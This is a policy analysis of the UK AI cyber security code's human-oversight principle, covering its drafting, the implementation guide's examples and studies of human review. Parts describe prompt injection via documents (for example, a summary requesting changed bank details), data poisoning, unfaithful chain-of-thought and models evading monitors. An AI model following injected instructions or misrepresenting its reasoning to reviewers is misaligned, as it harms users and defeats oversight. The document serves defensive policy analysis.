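# Principle 4 of the UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice: human responsibility and oversight for deployed AI systems

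## From the 2024 draft to the published Principle 4

Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", is one of the thirteen principles in DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the UK ministry in charge of technology policy, and it published the Code on 31 January 2025. Principle 4 concerns human oversight: arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. (The Code has a glossary, but DSIT put no entry for human oversight in it.)

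The Code is voluntary and covers attacks on AI systems, not AI safety at large. DSIT set this scope in the consultation paper that preceded the Code, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, where it also excluded the security risks that AI creates for everyone else. It justified a separate code by pointing to weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or hide instructions in material the model will later read (indirect prompt injection). Human oversight therefore has to be justified as a security measure. For example, a reviewer might notice that a payment system has begun to approve transactions it should block.

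DSIT assigned the duties in the Code by role:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System Operators embed or deploy one in their infrastructure.
- Data Custodians control the permissions, integrity and use policies of its data.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use it.

Another group, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies that may never interact with the system. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a firm that builds a model and deploys it in-house is both a Developer and a System Operator. Principle 4 applies mainly to Developers and System Operators.

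In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, but in its reply to the consultation, *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT explained that organisations that seek to adhere to the Code must meet at least every "shall". So if a provision changes from "shall" to "should", a company can ignore it and still claim to follow the Code.

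### The draft principle

DSIT opened its consultation, the Call for Views, on 15 May 2024 with a draft of twelve principles. It based the draft on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published in November 2023 with its US counterpart and agencies from other countries. DSIT also commissioned research. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 publications, but Garraghan warned that many came from a few sources and that there was little information on how to carry them out. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI.

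The draft's fourth principle was titled "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks". Three of its six provisions were requirements. Developers and System Operators had to put effective safeguards around model outputs, using non-AI components and processes (4.1). Developers had to validate that the system contained the controls specified by the Data Controller, the draft's name for the Data Custodian (4.2). Developers who offered outsiders an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, had to guard against attacks through it (4.6).

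The remaining provisions were recommendations. Developers should consider limiting how often anyone can query the model and how much computing a single query can use (4.3). Developers and System Operators should tell End-users which uses are prohibited (4.4) and be open with them about known limitations and possible failures, to protect against overreliance (4.5).

Human oversight appeared in one sentence of the draft principle, under 4.1, where DSIT noted that the safeguards "could also include the use of trained human oversight". In the draft's terminology, "could" is weaker than "should" and means only that something is possible. A company could therefore have met every requirement in the draft principle with an automatic output filter and no human reviewer.

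Much of the wording comes from the NCSC's Guidelines, most clearly the title. Under the heading on designing for security, NCSC wrote that "decisions around user interaction are informed by AI-specific risks" and gave examples. Three of those examples became provisions on guardrails around model outputs (4.1), prohibited uses (4.4) and controls on an API (4.6), the last almost word for word. The text of 4.5, on limitations and failure modes, comes from a different part of the Guidelines, on responsible release.

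But not everything in the principle comes from the Guidelines. They don't mention rate limits, though they make a broader point about controls on the query interface. They also don't raise the concern about overreliance or call for trained human oversight. The word "oversight" occurs once, in a list of things to weigh when designing a system. DSIT also strengthened what it borrowed. The NCSC wanted guardrails "if necessary", but DSIT dropped the condition and wrote "shall".

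### What respondents said

In Question 13 of the Call for Views, DSIT asked whether respondents supported the inclusion of Principle 4. DSIT received 123 responses to the consultation and 106 answers to this question. Of those, 84% supported inclusion, 8% opposed it and 8% did not know. Support across the twelve principles ran from 83% to 90%, which puts Principle 4 near the bottom of a narrow and very friendly range. Comments came from 47 supporters and 8 opponents. (The percentages imply only eight or nine opponents in total, so nearly all of them gave reasons.)

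DSIT sorted the comments into themes and called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it. Respondents most often asked for new provisions. They also frequently asked for changes to 4.4, 4.5 and the framing of the principle. Less common themes were changes to the other four provisions, a different title, more guidance, and complaints that the principle was too burdensome. DSIT also listed "framing" among the less common themes, which is inconsistent with its 15% threshold.

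DSIT did not quote or attribute any comments on Principle 4, or describe the new provisions that people wanted. Readers therefore learn very little about what anyone argued, and can't tell how many people, if any, asked for human oversight.

Some organisations published their own submissions, and several found the wording unclear or questioned where the principle belonged. techUK, the trade association for more than 1,000 technology companies, objected in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) that the meanings of "decisions on user interactions" and "overreliance" were not clear. One of its members asked whether 4.4 simply meant posting and enforcing terms of service, and how that would improve security. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, quoted Andrew Wright, a hospital's head of cyber security, in its *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (2024). He suggested adding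 the phrase about AI-specific risks to the title of Principle 2, which is roughly where the NCSC had originally put it.

Others focused on what to tell users. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, supported the principle in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*. It suggested that the government consider requiring Developers and System Operators to tell users about risks that are hard to contain, such as data poisoning. The accountancy body ACCA addressed draft 4.5 in its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) and proposed giving users a basic explanation of how the model works. Its example was a generative model that gives different answers to the same question, with a setting that affects how often this happens.

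The most relevant remark on human oversight under Question 13 came from IET, and it differs from the position DSIT eventually took. IET observed that the most advanced models work differently from rule-based systems, and that sometimes the best monitor for an AI is another AI. Elsewhere in the same submission, it stressed that operators need to be AI literate, because people may believe a system is performing properly when it is not. BCS answered "yes" to Question 13 without comment. Its larger demands were for a mandatory code and for an accountable person on the board or in senior management. That is a form of human responsibility, but it covers a company's security as a whole and can be met without anyone checking a model's outputs.

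None of these four bodies used Question 13 to ask for a provision on human review. These are only four of the 123 submissions, so they cannot show what the other respondents wanted.

### The rewrite

DSIT said it changed the principle so much because some respondents had misinterpreted its focus and others were concerned about the extent and burden of its requirements. It changed the title to make the focus on human responsibility clear.

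The first reason is a little odd, because the draft principle said hardly anything about human responsibility. Only one of its six provisions mentioned a human overseer, and only as an option, so respondents who missed the theme had not read carelessly. Officials may have intended that focus all along, but DSIT changed the subject of the written principle and was wrong to describe this as having only "clarified" it.

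The complaint about burden fits the outcome better, since the published principle demands less, but only a minority made it. By DSIT's threshold, at most eight of the 55 respondents who commented can have done so, or at most fifteen if DSIT took its percentage from all 106. techUK also worried about burden, but about provisions in other principles. Neither complaint explains why human oversight became the principle's main focus, since DSIT could have answered both with a clearer title and a shorter list of the same duties.

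The table follows each draft provision to its place in the published Code.

| Draft, May 2024 | Published Code, January 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Developers and System Operators **shall** provide non-AI safeguards around outputs; human oversight is an optional example | 4.1 Developers and/or System Operators **should** build in and maintain capabilities for human oversight | The example became the provision, and "shall" became "should" |
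| 4.2 Developers **shall** take steps to validate that the Data Controller's controls are in the system | 4.4 Developers **should** verify that the Data Custodian's security controls are in the system | "Shall" became "should"; only security controls remain |
| 4.3 Developers **should** consider limits on query rate and resource use | No equivalent in Principle 4 | DSIT removed it; rate limits survive as an example in 6.2 |
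| 4.4 Developers and System Operators **should** ensure End-users know of prohibited uses | 4.5 The same recommendation | Light rewording |
| 4.5 Developers and System Operators **should** be open about limitations, to prevent overreliance | No equivalent in Principle 4 | No comment from DSIT |
| 4.6 Developers who offer an API **shall** protect against attacks through it | 6.2 The same requirement | Moved to Principle 6, still a "shall" |
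| None | 4.2 Developers **should** make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for | New |
| None | 4.3 Developers and/or System Operators **shall** build, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce risk through human oversight, where such oversight is a risk control | New, and the only "shall" |

The 2024 draft already had a Principle 4, and respondents to the consultation voted on it. DSIT then rewrote most of it, so the title, provisions 4.2 and 4.3, and the substance of 4.1 are new. The only principle DSIT added after the consultation was Principle 13, on disposing of data and models at the end of their life.

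Three of the six provisions in the draft principle were requirements, compared with one of five in the published version. This comparison slightly overstates the loosening, because the API duty is still a requirement but has moved elsewhere in the Code. The one "shall" left in Principle 4, however, is conditional. It applies where human oversight is a "risk control", meaning a measure someone relies on to make a harm less likely or less severe. An organisation that does not rely on human oversight in this way can ignore the whole of Principle 4 and still claim to follow the Code.

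The published Code dropped both the "shall" in draft 4.1 and the duty it imposed, which was to surround a model's outputs with effective safeguards of any form. The closest remaining requirement is 2.2, under which DSIT expects Developers and System Operators to design systems that withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. That requirement is broader and does not single out outputs. Human oversight, which the draft treated as one optional way of meeting the old duty, is now a recommendation in its own right.

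The provision on Data Custodians' controls became a recommendation in the published Code, which DSIT did not mention in its account of the changes. DSIT described the change to the provision as an addition, saying Developers would now need to "verify (and validate)" that the controls were in place, but the published provision has only "verify". (In engineering, verifying a system usually means checking it against its specification, and validating it means checking that it does the job its users need.) The result is close to techUK's request that Developers "should take steps to verify" the controls. The trade body may have influenced the change, but DSIT credited no one and did not adopt techUK's other suggestion, that equivalent solutions should count too.

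The published principle has a new title but lists the same four references beneath it as the draft did. They are to material from OWASP, MITRE, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Microsoft, which Garraghan's company Mindgard had matched to the draft. This material may well contain something useful on human oversight, but its presence is no evidence that DSIT consulted new research on the subject before rewriting the principle around it.

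The remaining provision, draft 4.5, covered limitations and overreliance. It was among the provisions that respondents most often wanted to change, but DSIT's response explained only what happened to the other five. Draft 4.5 was probably removed because draft 10.3.1 also covered limitations and failure modes, and a version of that duty survives in Principle 10. However, draft 10.3.1 did not mention overreliance, and the word does not appear in the published Code.

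## What developers and operators are asked to build, and what users should be told

Each provision in Principle 4 is a single sentence, and none of them describes a particular design. For examples, organisations have to turn to the guide that DSIT published with the Code. DSIT commissioned it from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, and its officials reviewed each version together with the NCSC's. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, suggests measures for each provision in four scenarios:

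- An organisation builds a chatbot for staff or customers on another company's large language model (an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own).
- A mid-size software company takes a freely available model, trains it further and hosts it as a fraud detector for financial transactions.
- A technology company develops a new language model that also handles audio and images, and sells access to it.
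- A small organisation develops a language model for a specific use, such as contract negotiation, and releases it for others to use and adapt.

These are examples, and organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. Sotiropoulos left out any method for checking compliance because he regarded that as a job for standards bodies and the certification industry.

### Cancelling an output or holding it back

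Under 4.1, DSIT recommends that "Developers and/or System Operators" build in and maintain capabilities for human oversight when they design an AI system. The "and/or" is a weak point because it leaves unclear which of them is responsible. If a company buys a finished chatbot, the seller and the buyer can each assume the other will provide a way to stop it.

Sotiropoulos is concerned about wrong outputs that people find hard to interpret, verify or override. He suggests two kinds of control and illustrates both with the chatbot. The chatbot can schedule appointments and order office supplies on its own. He rates the impact of these actions as low to moderate, so he chooses an override, in which the order goes through at once but a person can cancel it. Another feature provides customers with personalised packages, which carry high legal and reputational risks. For this he chooses manual release,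 in which an operator must review each package on a screen and approve it before it goes out.

The difference between an override and manual release matters most when nobody is paying attention. With an override, the chatbot keeps placing orders, whereas manual release leaves packages waiting in a queue, which is annoying but safe. If an attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot reads, the attack succeeds under an override unless somebody notices in time. Under manual release, the attacker also has to get a bad output past a reviewer. But someone must look at every package, including the great majority that are fine, and a bored reviewer may start approving them unread.

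The choice between the two should depend on more than impact. An override is useful only if a person finds out about the action in time and can undo it. Most emails are low-impact, for example, but nobody can unsend them. In another part of the guide, Sotiropoulos describes an organisation that switches off its chatbot's email function after attackers abuse it through prompt injection. An override would have done little for that organisation. Volume matters too, since an attacker can turn one harmless order for printer paper into a thousand.

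Limits on what the chatbot can do are a useful backstop because they work even when no one is watching. In 2.6, DSIT requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that Developers and System Operators assess the risks of granting them. Sotiropoulos suggests listing every service the chatbot connects to and asking a security specialist what harm it could do with that access. He also suggests checking what happens if the chatbot uses the services in the wrong order. A spending cap on the chatbot's ordering account would fit this approach and make the override for office supplies much easier to defend.

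The controls Sotiropoulos proposes for language models under 4.1 are less convincing. For the company that sells access to its model, he suggests that human moderators approve content before publication. The company would usually have no opportunity to do this, because customers send requests through an API and publish the results themselves. Moderation could work for a small gallery of examples on the company's own website. For the openly released model, he suggests tools for reporting harmful content. A report may help the developer improve the next version, but it doesn't block or reverse the output.

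He also recommends checking the reviewers. For a hiring version of the chatbot, the organisation would regularly sample candidates whom the AI had flagged as unsuitable and assess whether staff were right to confirm or overrule it. It would look for patterns of misreading or bias, then use the findings to improve the training, the guidelines or the AI's criteria. This is a good idea, although sampling only flagged candidates would miss unsuitable ones whom the AI let through. For the small organisation, Sotiropoulos calls such checks "a nice to have".

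### Making outputs easier to assess

Provision 4.2 applies only to Developers. DSIT recommends that they make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, such as by making the outputs explainable or interpretable. The Code's glossary defines explainability as an AI system's ability to provide "human-understandable insights into its decision-making process".

Oversight fails when a reviewer has the power to stop an output but can't tell whether to use it. Sotiropoulos proposes interfaces that show outputs, reasons and logs clearly, and warns against designs that condition people to click an approve button. His fraud detector has a dashboard of flagged transactions, each with the factors behind the model's decision. Under 4.1, he names SHAP and LIME as techniques that could supply those factors. SHAP splits a model's score into contributions from each input, while LIME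 fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It builds on a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average score over a set of typical transactions. It then reveals the inputs of the transaction being explained one at a time and records how much each one moves the score. Since the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order. Three inputs have only six possible orders, but thirty have far too many to try, so for many models the software estimates the average. Each input's average is its contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the baseline and the final score.

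Here is an invented example, for a payment that the fraud detector has flagged:

| Input | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.05 |
| Large amount | +0.40 | 0.45 |
| New payee | +0.25 | 0.70 |
| Known device | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The reviewer learns that the amount and the payee raised the score, and that the familiar device lowered it a little. That is a sensible place to start investigating, perhaps by asking the customer who the payee is. The display could also expose an attack on the model. If an attacker had poisoned the training data so that a certain payment reference made any transaction look innocent, that reference might have an unusually large negative contribution.

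But the contributions explain the model's score, which may be wrong. If a thief has stolen the customer's phone, the device still counts as "known" and still lowers the score by 0.10. SHAP would show this reduction accurately, but a reviewer who trusted it would be wrongly reassured. A score of 0.60 also doesn't mean a 60% chance of fraud unless someone has checked that about 60% of payments with that score are fraudulent.

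The averaging also hides combinations. Suppose the large amount adds 0.20 to the score when SHAP reveals it before the payee and 0.60 when SHAP reveals it after. Each happens in half the orders, so the table shows +0.40. The model was really responding to a large payment to a stranger, but the reviewer sees two separate items and has to guess that they belong together.

A bigger security gap is that the dashboard shows only flagged transactions. An attacker who learns to keep payments just below the threshold will never appear on it, however good the explanations are.

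Explanations can also help attackers, and the guide's advice on this conflicts. Under 9.4, DSIT recommends that Developers check that outputs don't allow System Operators or End-users to reverse engineer non-public parts of a model. For the fraud detector, Sotiropoulos takes this to mean looking for outputs that reveal which inputs matter most, and replacing explicit results with broad risk levels "to obscure decision logic". But his dashboard displays that logic. The obvious compromise is to show the details to authorised reviewers and the broad levels to everyone else. He doesn't say this explicitly, though, and the reviewers may well work for the System Operator, one of the groups that 9.4 is meant to prevent from reverse engineering the model.

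### When the model explains itself

For language models, Sotiropoulos suggests different aids under 4.2. The company that sells access would supply confidence scores and summaries of the model's reasoning. The small organisation's legal model would cite the principles or past cases that influenced its answer.

A language model's explanation of its own reasoning is weaker evidence than a SHAP table. SHAP software works out how much each input contributed to a score from outside the model, by changing the inputs and recording how the score changes. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and it is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

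In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most of these cases, a reviewer who read the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had decided the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

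Models can also give a plausible account of a method they didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

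Written reasoning has some value. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. So a reviewer can probably learn more from the reasoning behind a long, difficult piece of work than from a justification of a quick answer. The summary of reasoning that Sotiropoulos suggests may leave out the parts that reveal what the model was doing.

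Attacks make the problem worse. If hidden instructions in a document can change a model's answer, they can also make the model give the reviewer an innocent explanation for it.

The legal references are more useful, for a slightly different reason from the one in the guide. A lawyer can look up a case, confirm that it exists and see whether it supports the conclusion, even if she can't easily tell whether it influenced the model's answer. That is enough for 4.2, which is about assessing outputs. Developers of language models would do better to give reviewers evidence they can check independently than a description of the model's supposed reasoning.

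### Verifying the Data Custodian's controls

In Provision 4.4, DSIT recommends that Developers verify that the system includes the security controls specified by the Data Custodian. This check, which has little to do with reviewing outputs, addresses cases where the system doesn't protect data in the way the organisation has decided it must.

Sotiropoulos's example for the chatbot is data retention. If the Data Custodian decides that the organisation must delete conversations after 30 days, the Developer builds an automatic purge, and regular audits confirm that it works. An auditor might create a test conversation, wait 31 days and search for it, preferably in the logs and backups as well as the main database. Sotiropoulos wants Developers to test whether controls are effective as well as present, which restores some of the validation that DSIT described in its response but left out of the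 provision.

Under 2.5, DSIT requires Data Custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data and the controls that protect it, but only recommends that Developers check that those controls exist. This seems the wrong way round, since a Data Custodian can't be sure that the intended use suits the controls if nobody has checked that they exist.

### What users should be told

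DSIT spread the information that End-users should receive over three principles:

| Provision | What End-users learn | Who tells them | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Prohibited uses | Developers and System Operators | "Should" |
| 10.2.1 | Appropriate use, limitations and potential failure modes | System Operators | "Shall" |
| 3.2 | Security threats that Developers cannot resolve | System Operators | "Shall" |

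Provision 4.5 is meant to prevent unintentional misuse of a system. In the chatbot scenario, Sotiropoulos would tell users at the start of each conversation not to upload classified internal documents, and explain that the model might memorise and leak them. Staff could use the fraud detector to monitor a person's spending without consent, so its operators would learn in training that this is forbidden. For the company that sells access to its model, he would only list prohibited uses in the usage policies and terms and conditions. techUK's member had asked whether the draft provision meant anything more than terms of service, and in this scenario it does not.

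A notice won't stop people who intend to break the rules or who never read it. Sotiropoulos therefore adds a separate measure, monitoring for prohibited uses. The chatbot would detect and block personal data, and the organisation would audit its logs. The fraud detector would raise an alert when someone's pattern of access looked unauthorised. These protections are much stronger than a notice, but 4.5 covers only awareness, so a company can follow it in full by publishing a list of prohibited uses, even if it never checks whether anyone obeys the list.

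Neither the licence terms nor the refusal training is a strong safeguard for the openly released model. Sotiropoulos would ban phishing and misinformation in the licence, train the model to refuse such requests, and watermark its output (add a hidden pattern that lets people recognise it later). But he notes that others could fine-tune the model to produce misinformation. Someone willing to do that can probably also train away the refusals, and is unlikely to worry about the licence.

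The duty to explain limitations is now stricter than the duty to explain prohibited uses. Draft 10.3.1, which overlapped with draft 4.5, only recommended that Developers explain limitations. It became 10.2.1, and DSIT said it had made System Operators responsible and changed "should" to "shall" after stakeholder feedback. System Operators may not know how a model fails, so under 10.2 an external Developer must give them all the information they need.

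Sotiropoulos gives examples of warnings that would help anyone checking outputs. Users of the chatbot learn that it may struggle with complex or ambiguous questions and that they should turn to a human when the stakes are high. Users of the fraud detector learn that its predictions may be less accurate in unusual market conditions. The company that sells access to its model warns customers that the model can produce plausible falsehoods, including code with security holes.

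The bank employee who reviews flagged payments counts as an End-user because she uses the system for her work. Under the Code, her employer must tell her when the model is likely to be wrong but, oddly, the Developer need not give her a screen that helps her spot its errors.

Provision 3.2 covers security threats that the Developer cannot resolve. System Operators must be told about these threats so that they can include them in their own threat modelling, a structured search for ways someone could attack a system, and they must then inform End-users. DSIT's draft required both groups to be told but did not specify who should tell End-users. The final wording is close to the IET's suggestion about risks that are hard to contain.

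A chatbot that summarises documents may follow instructions hidden in them. Sotiropoulos recommends making sure that System Operators know this, so that they can add checks on PDF files. A user who knows about the risk has reason to be suspicious when a summary of an invoice ends with a request to change the supplier's bank details.

Deciding how much to tell users is harder. DSIT recommends detailed descriptions of the risks, their potential impacts and what to do about them. But End-users include ordinary consumers, and a detailed account of an unsolved weakness could also help anyone who wants to exploit it. The provision has no exception for such cases. Because it says only that this detail "should" be given, a System Operator can warn users that a threat exists and advise them how to respond without disclosing the method of attack.

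## Testing whether human review reduces risk

Provision 4.3, the only requirement in Principle 4, applies where human oversight is a risk control, such as when a bank relies on staff to catch its fraud detector's mistakes. In these cases, DSIT requires the Developer, the System Operator or both to "design, develop, verify, and maintain technical measures" that reduce the risk through that oversight.

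"Verify" could require the bank to check only that the reviewer's screen loads and the reject button works, or, more broadly, that staff who use the screen actually stop bad payments. The broader reading fits the purpose better, because a working button does little to reduce risk if staff rarely press it at the right moment. But DSIT set no minimum risk reduction and no way to measure one, so a company could defend the narrow reading.

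The guide's examples leave open whether human review reduces risk. Sotiropoulos warns that poor measures can overburden reviewers or give them too little support. For a chatbot that triages requests, he would show reviewers the key inputs behind each decision and let them change the decision before the case goes further. Fraud reviewers would see flagged transactions ranked by risk. The company that sells access to its model would attach a score to outputs that may contain bias or sensitive information. For the openly released model, he lists extra safety training and logging, which have little to do with human review.

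None of these examples involves checking whether reviewers' decisions are correct. His spot checks of those decisions come under 4.1 and his warning about approve buttons comes under 4.2, both of which are only recommendations. A company can therefore follow his examples for the one binding provision without finding out whether its reviewers make good decisions.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Reviewers can miss the AI's mistakes, and they can also overrule it when it was right. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is:

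*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term represents the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second represents those the reviewer introduces. The invented figures below are for 10,000 decisions with *e* = 2% and *f* = 1%, where all errors are equally serious.

| What the reviewer checks | Detection rate | AI errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 200 | 0 | 200 |
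| All 10,000 | 40% | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| All 10,000 | 70% | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| The riskiest 1,000, which contain 150 of the errors | 40% | 140 | 8.5 | 148.5 |

A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors and checks everything makes matters worse. Review helps only if *d* exceeds *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 49% here. The last row shows that when cases are ranked by risk, the same reviewer does more good than the better one who checks everything. This depends on the ranking being sound, so the bank should test it by adding a random sample of low-ranked cases to the queue.

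Review gets harder to justify as the AI improves. If only 0.5% of outputs were wrong, there would be 50 errors to find, and a reviewer who checked every output would introduce about 100 new ones. Even if the reviewer caught all 50, the bank would have more errors than it would without review.

Assuming that AI errors and wrongful overrides do equal harm is convenient but often wrong. If an AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the 200 errors add up to 2,000 units of harm without review. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors reduces the total to 1,298, so she is worth having after all.

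If an attacker poisoned the data and raised the AI's error rate to 20%, the same reviewer would cut 2,000 errors to 1,280. A reviewer who does slight harm in normal conditions could therefore be very useful during an attack, provided that she still catches 40% of the errors. She may not, since errors that an attacker has chosen are probably harder to spot than ordinary ones. A company that relies on reviewers for security needs to measure how often they catch that kind of error.

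### What happens when people review AI

Ben Green's influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies also create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shirk accountability. He proposed requiring agencies to justify their use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the University of Michigan's Ford School, where he is a professor, quoted him on overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads.

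*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) partly supports Green. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' *g* to express differences between groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

For 4.3, the relevant comparison is between the AI with a human reviewer and the AI alone, because the company wants to know what the reviewer adds. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI had 73% accuracy both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people working with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone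 scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so there are presumably more cases now where adding a reviewer makes the results worse.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the applicants in each pair. One group decided alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI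 that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead to discrimination.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. People who decided alone favoured women, but people with the generic AI discriminated against them. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that aversion to the AI was a bigger problem. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

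Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, but nothing for being fair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers would behave if their employer rewarded them for catching discrimination. However, professionals said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so the experiment's incentives may resemble those at work.

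Automation bias appears more plainly in trials with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other half. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores cover all six cases, so the gap on the three with planted errors was probably larger.

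*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values for the formula. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at the answer and citations from an AI system called CORA, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, but they performed poorly as reviewers of CORA's answers. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the decisions and that the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* was 34%. In the other 644, where CORA was right, they finished with a wrong answer 67 times, so *f* was 10%. The physicians' final answers contained 128 errors, compared with the 92 that would have resulted from using CORA's answers unreviewed.

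The physicians were answering exam-style questions, with no patient to examine, and had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Still, a company with similar results could easily report, truthfully, that staff make far fewer mistakes with the AI, and miss that the review step increases errors.

### Whether explanations help

Explanations are the guide's main aid for reviewers, but the evidence for them is disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. Gaudeul and colleagues used LIME to show participants how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant. Participants with the generic AI could see gender among the graded characteristics, but the AI's preference for men still influenced their choices. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of AI in medicine, describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues,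 who found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Chanda and colleagues found that citations make wrong answers more persuasive, even though readers can check them. In cases where physicians started with the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. A developer who adds citations should therefore test whether reviewers can tell real support from apparent support.

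Explanations may be more useful to people who later learn whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but not this feedback, human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

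The finding is still plausible, and it is easy to act on in some jobs. A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent and can tell the reviewer. An employer can't give reviewers the same feedback on rejected candidates, because it never learns how they would have performed.

### Better design, training and incentives

Defenders of human review can reply to Green that these studies tested badly designed review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a better design, in which reviewers would know that they may override the AI, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Their careers would not be penalised if they overrode the AI while working to a speed target. Someone would also check the cases where they agreed with the AI, as well as those where they disagreed, because a reviewer who approves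 everything would otherwise go unchecked.

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output, but this training was not enough to stop the planted errors from misleading them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also supports the point about incentives. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. The survey attributes much of the bias to participants who had no reason to check carefully. That may be right, but experts also know more, so these comparisons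 can't separate the effects of knowledge and motivation.

A trial with pathologists shows that review can go well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). This low rate overstates how well review worked, because the model was wrong only 120 times and so there were few chances for it to mislead anyone. Twelve observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is about a tenth of the model's errors, which is still far better than the dermatology result.

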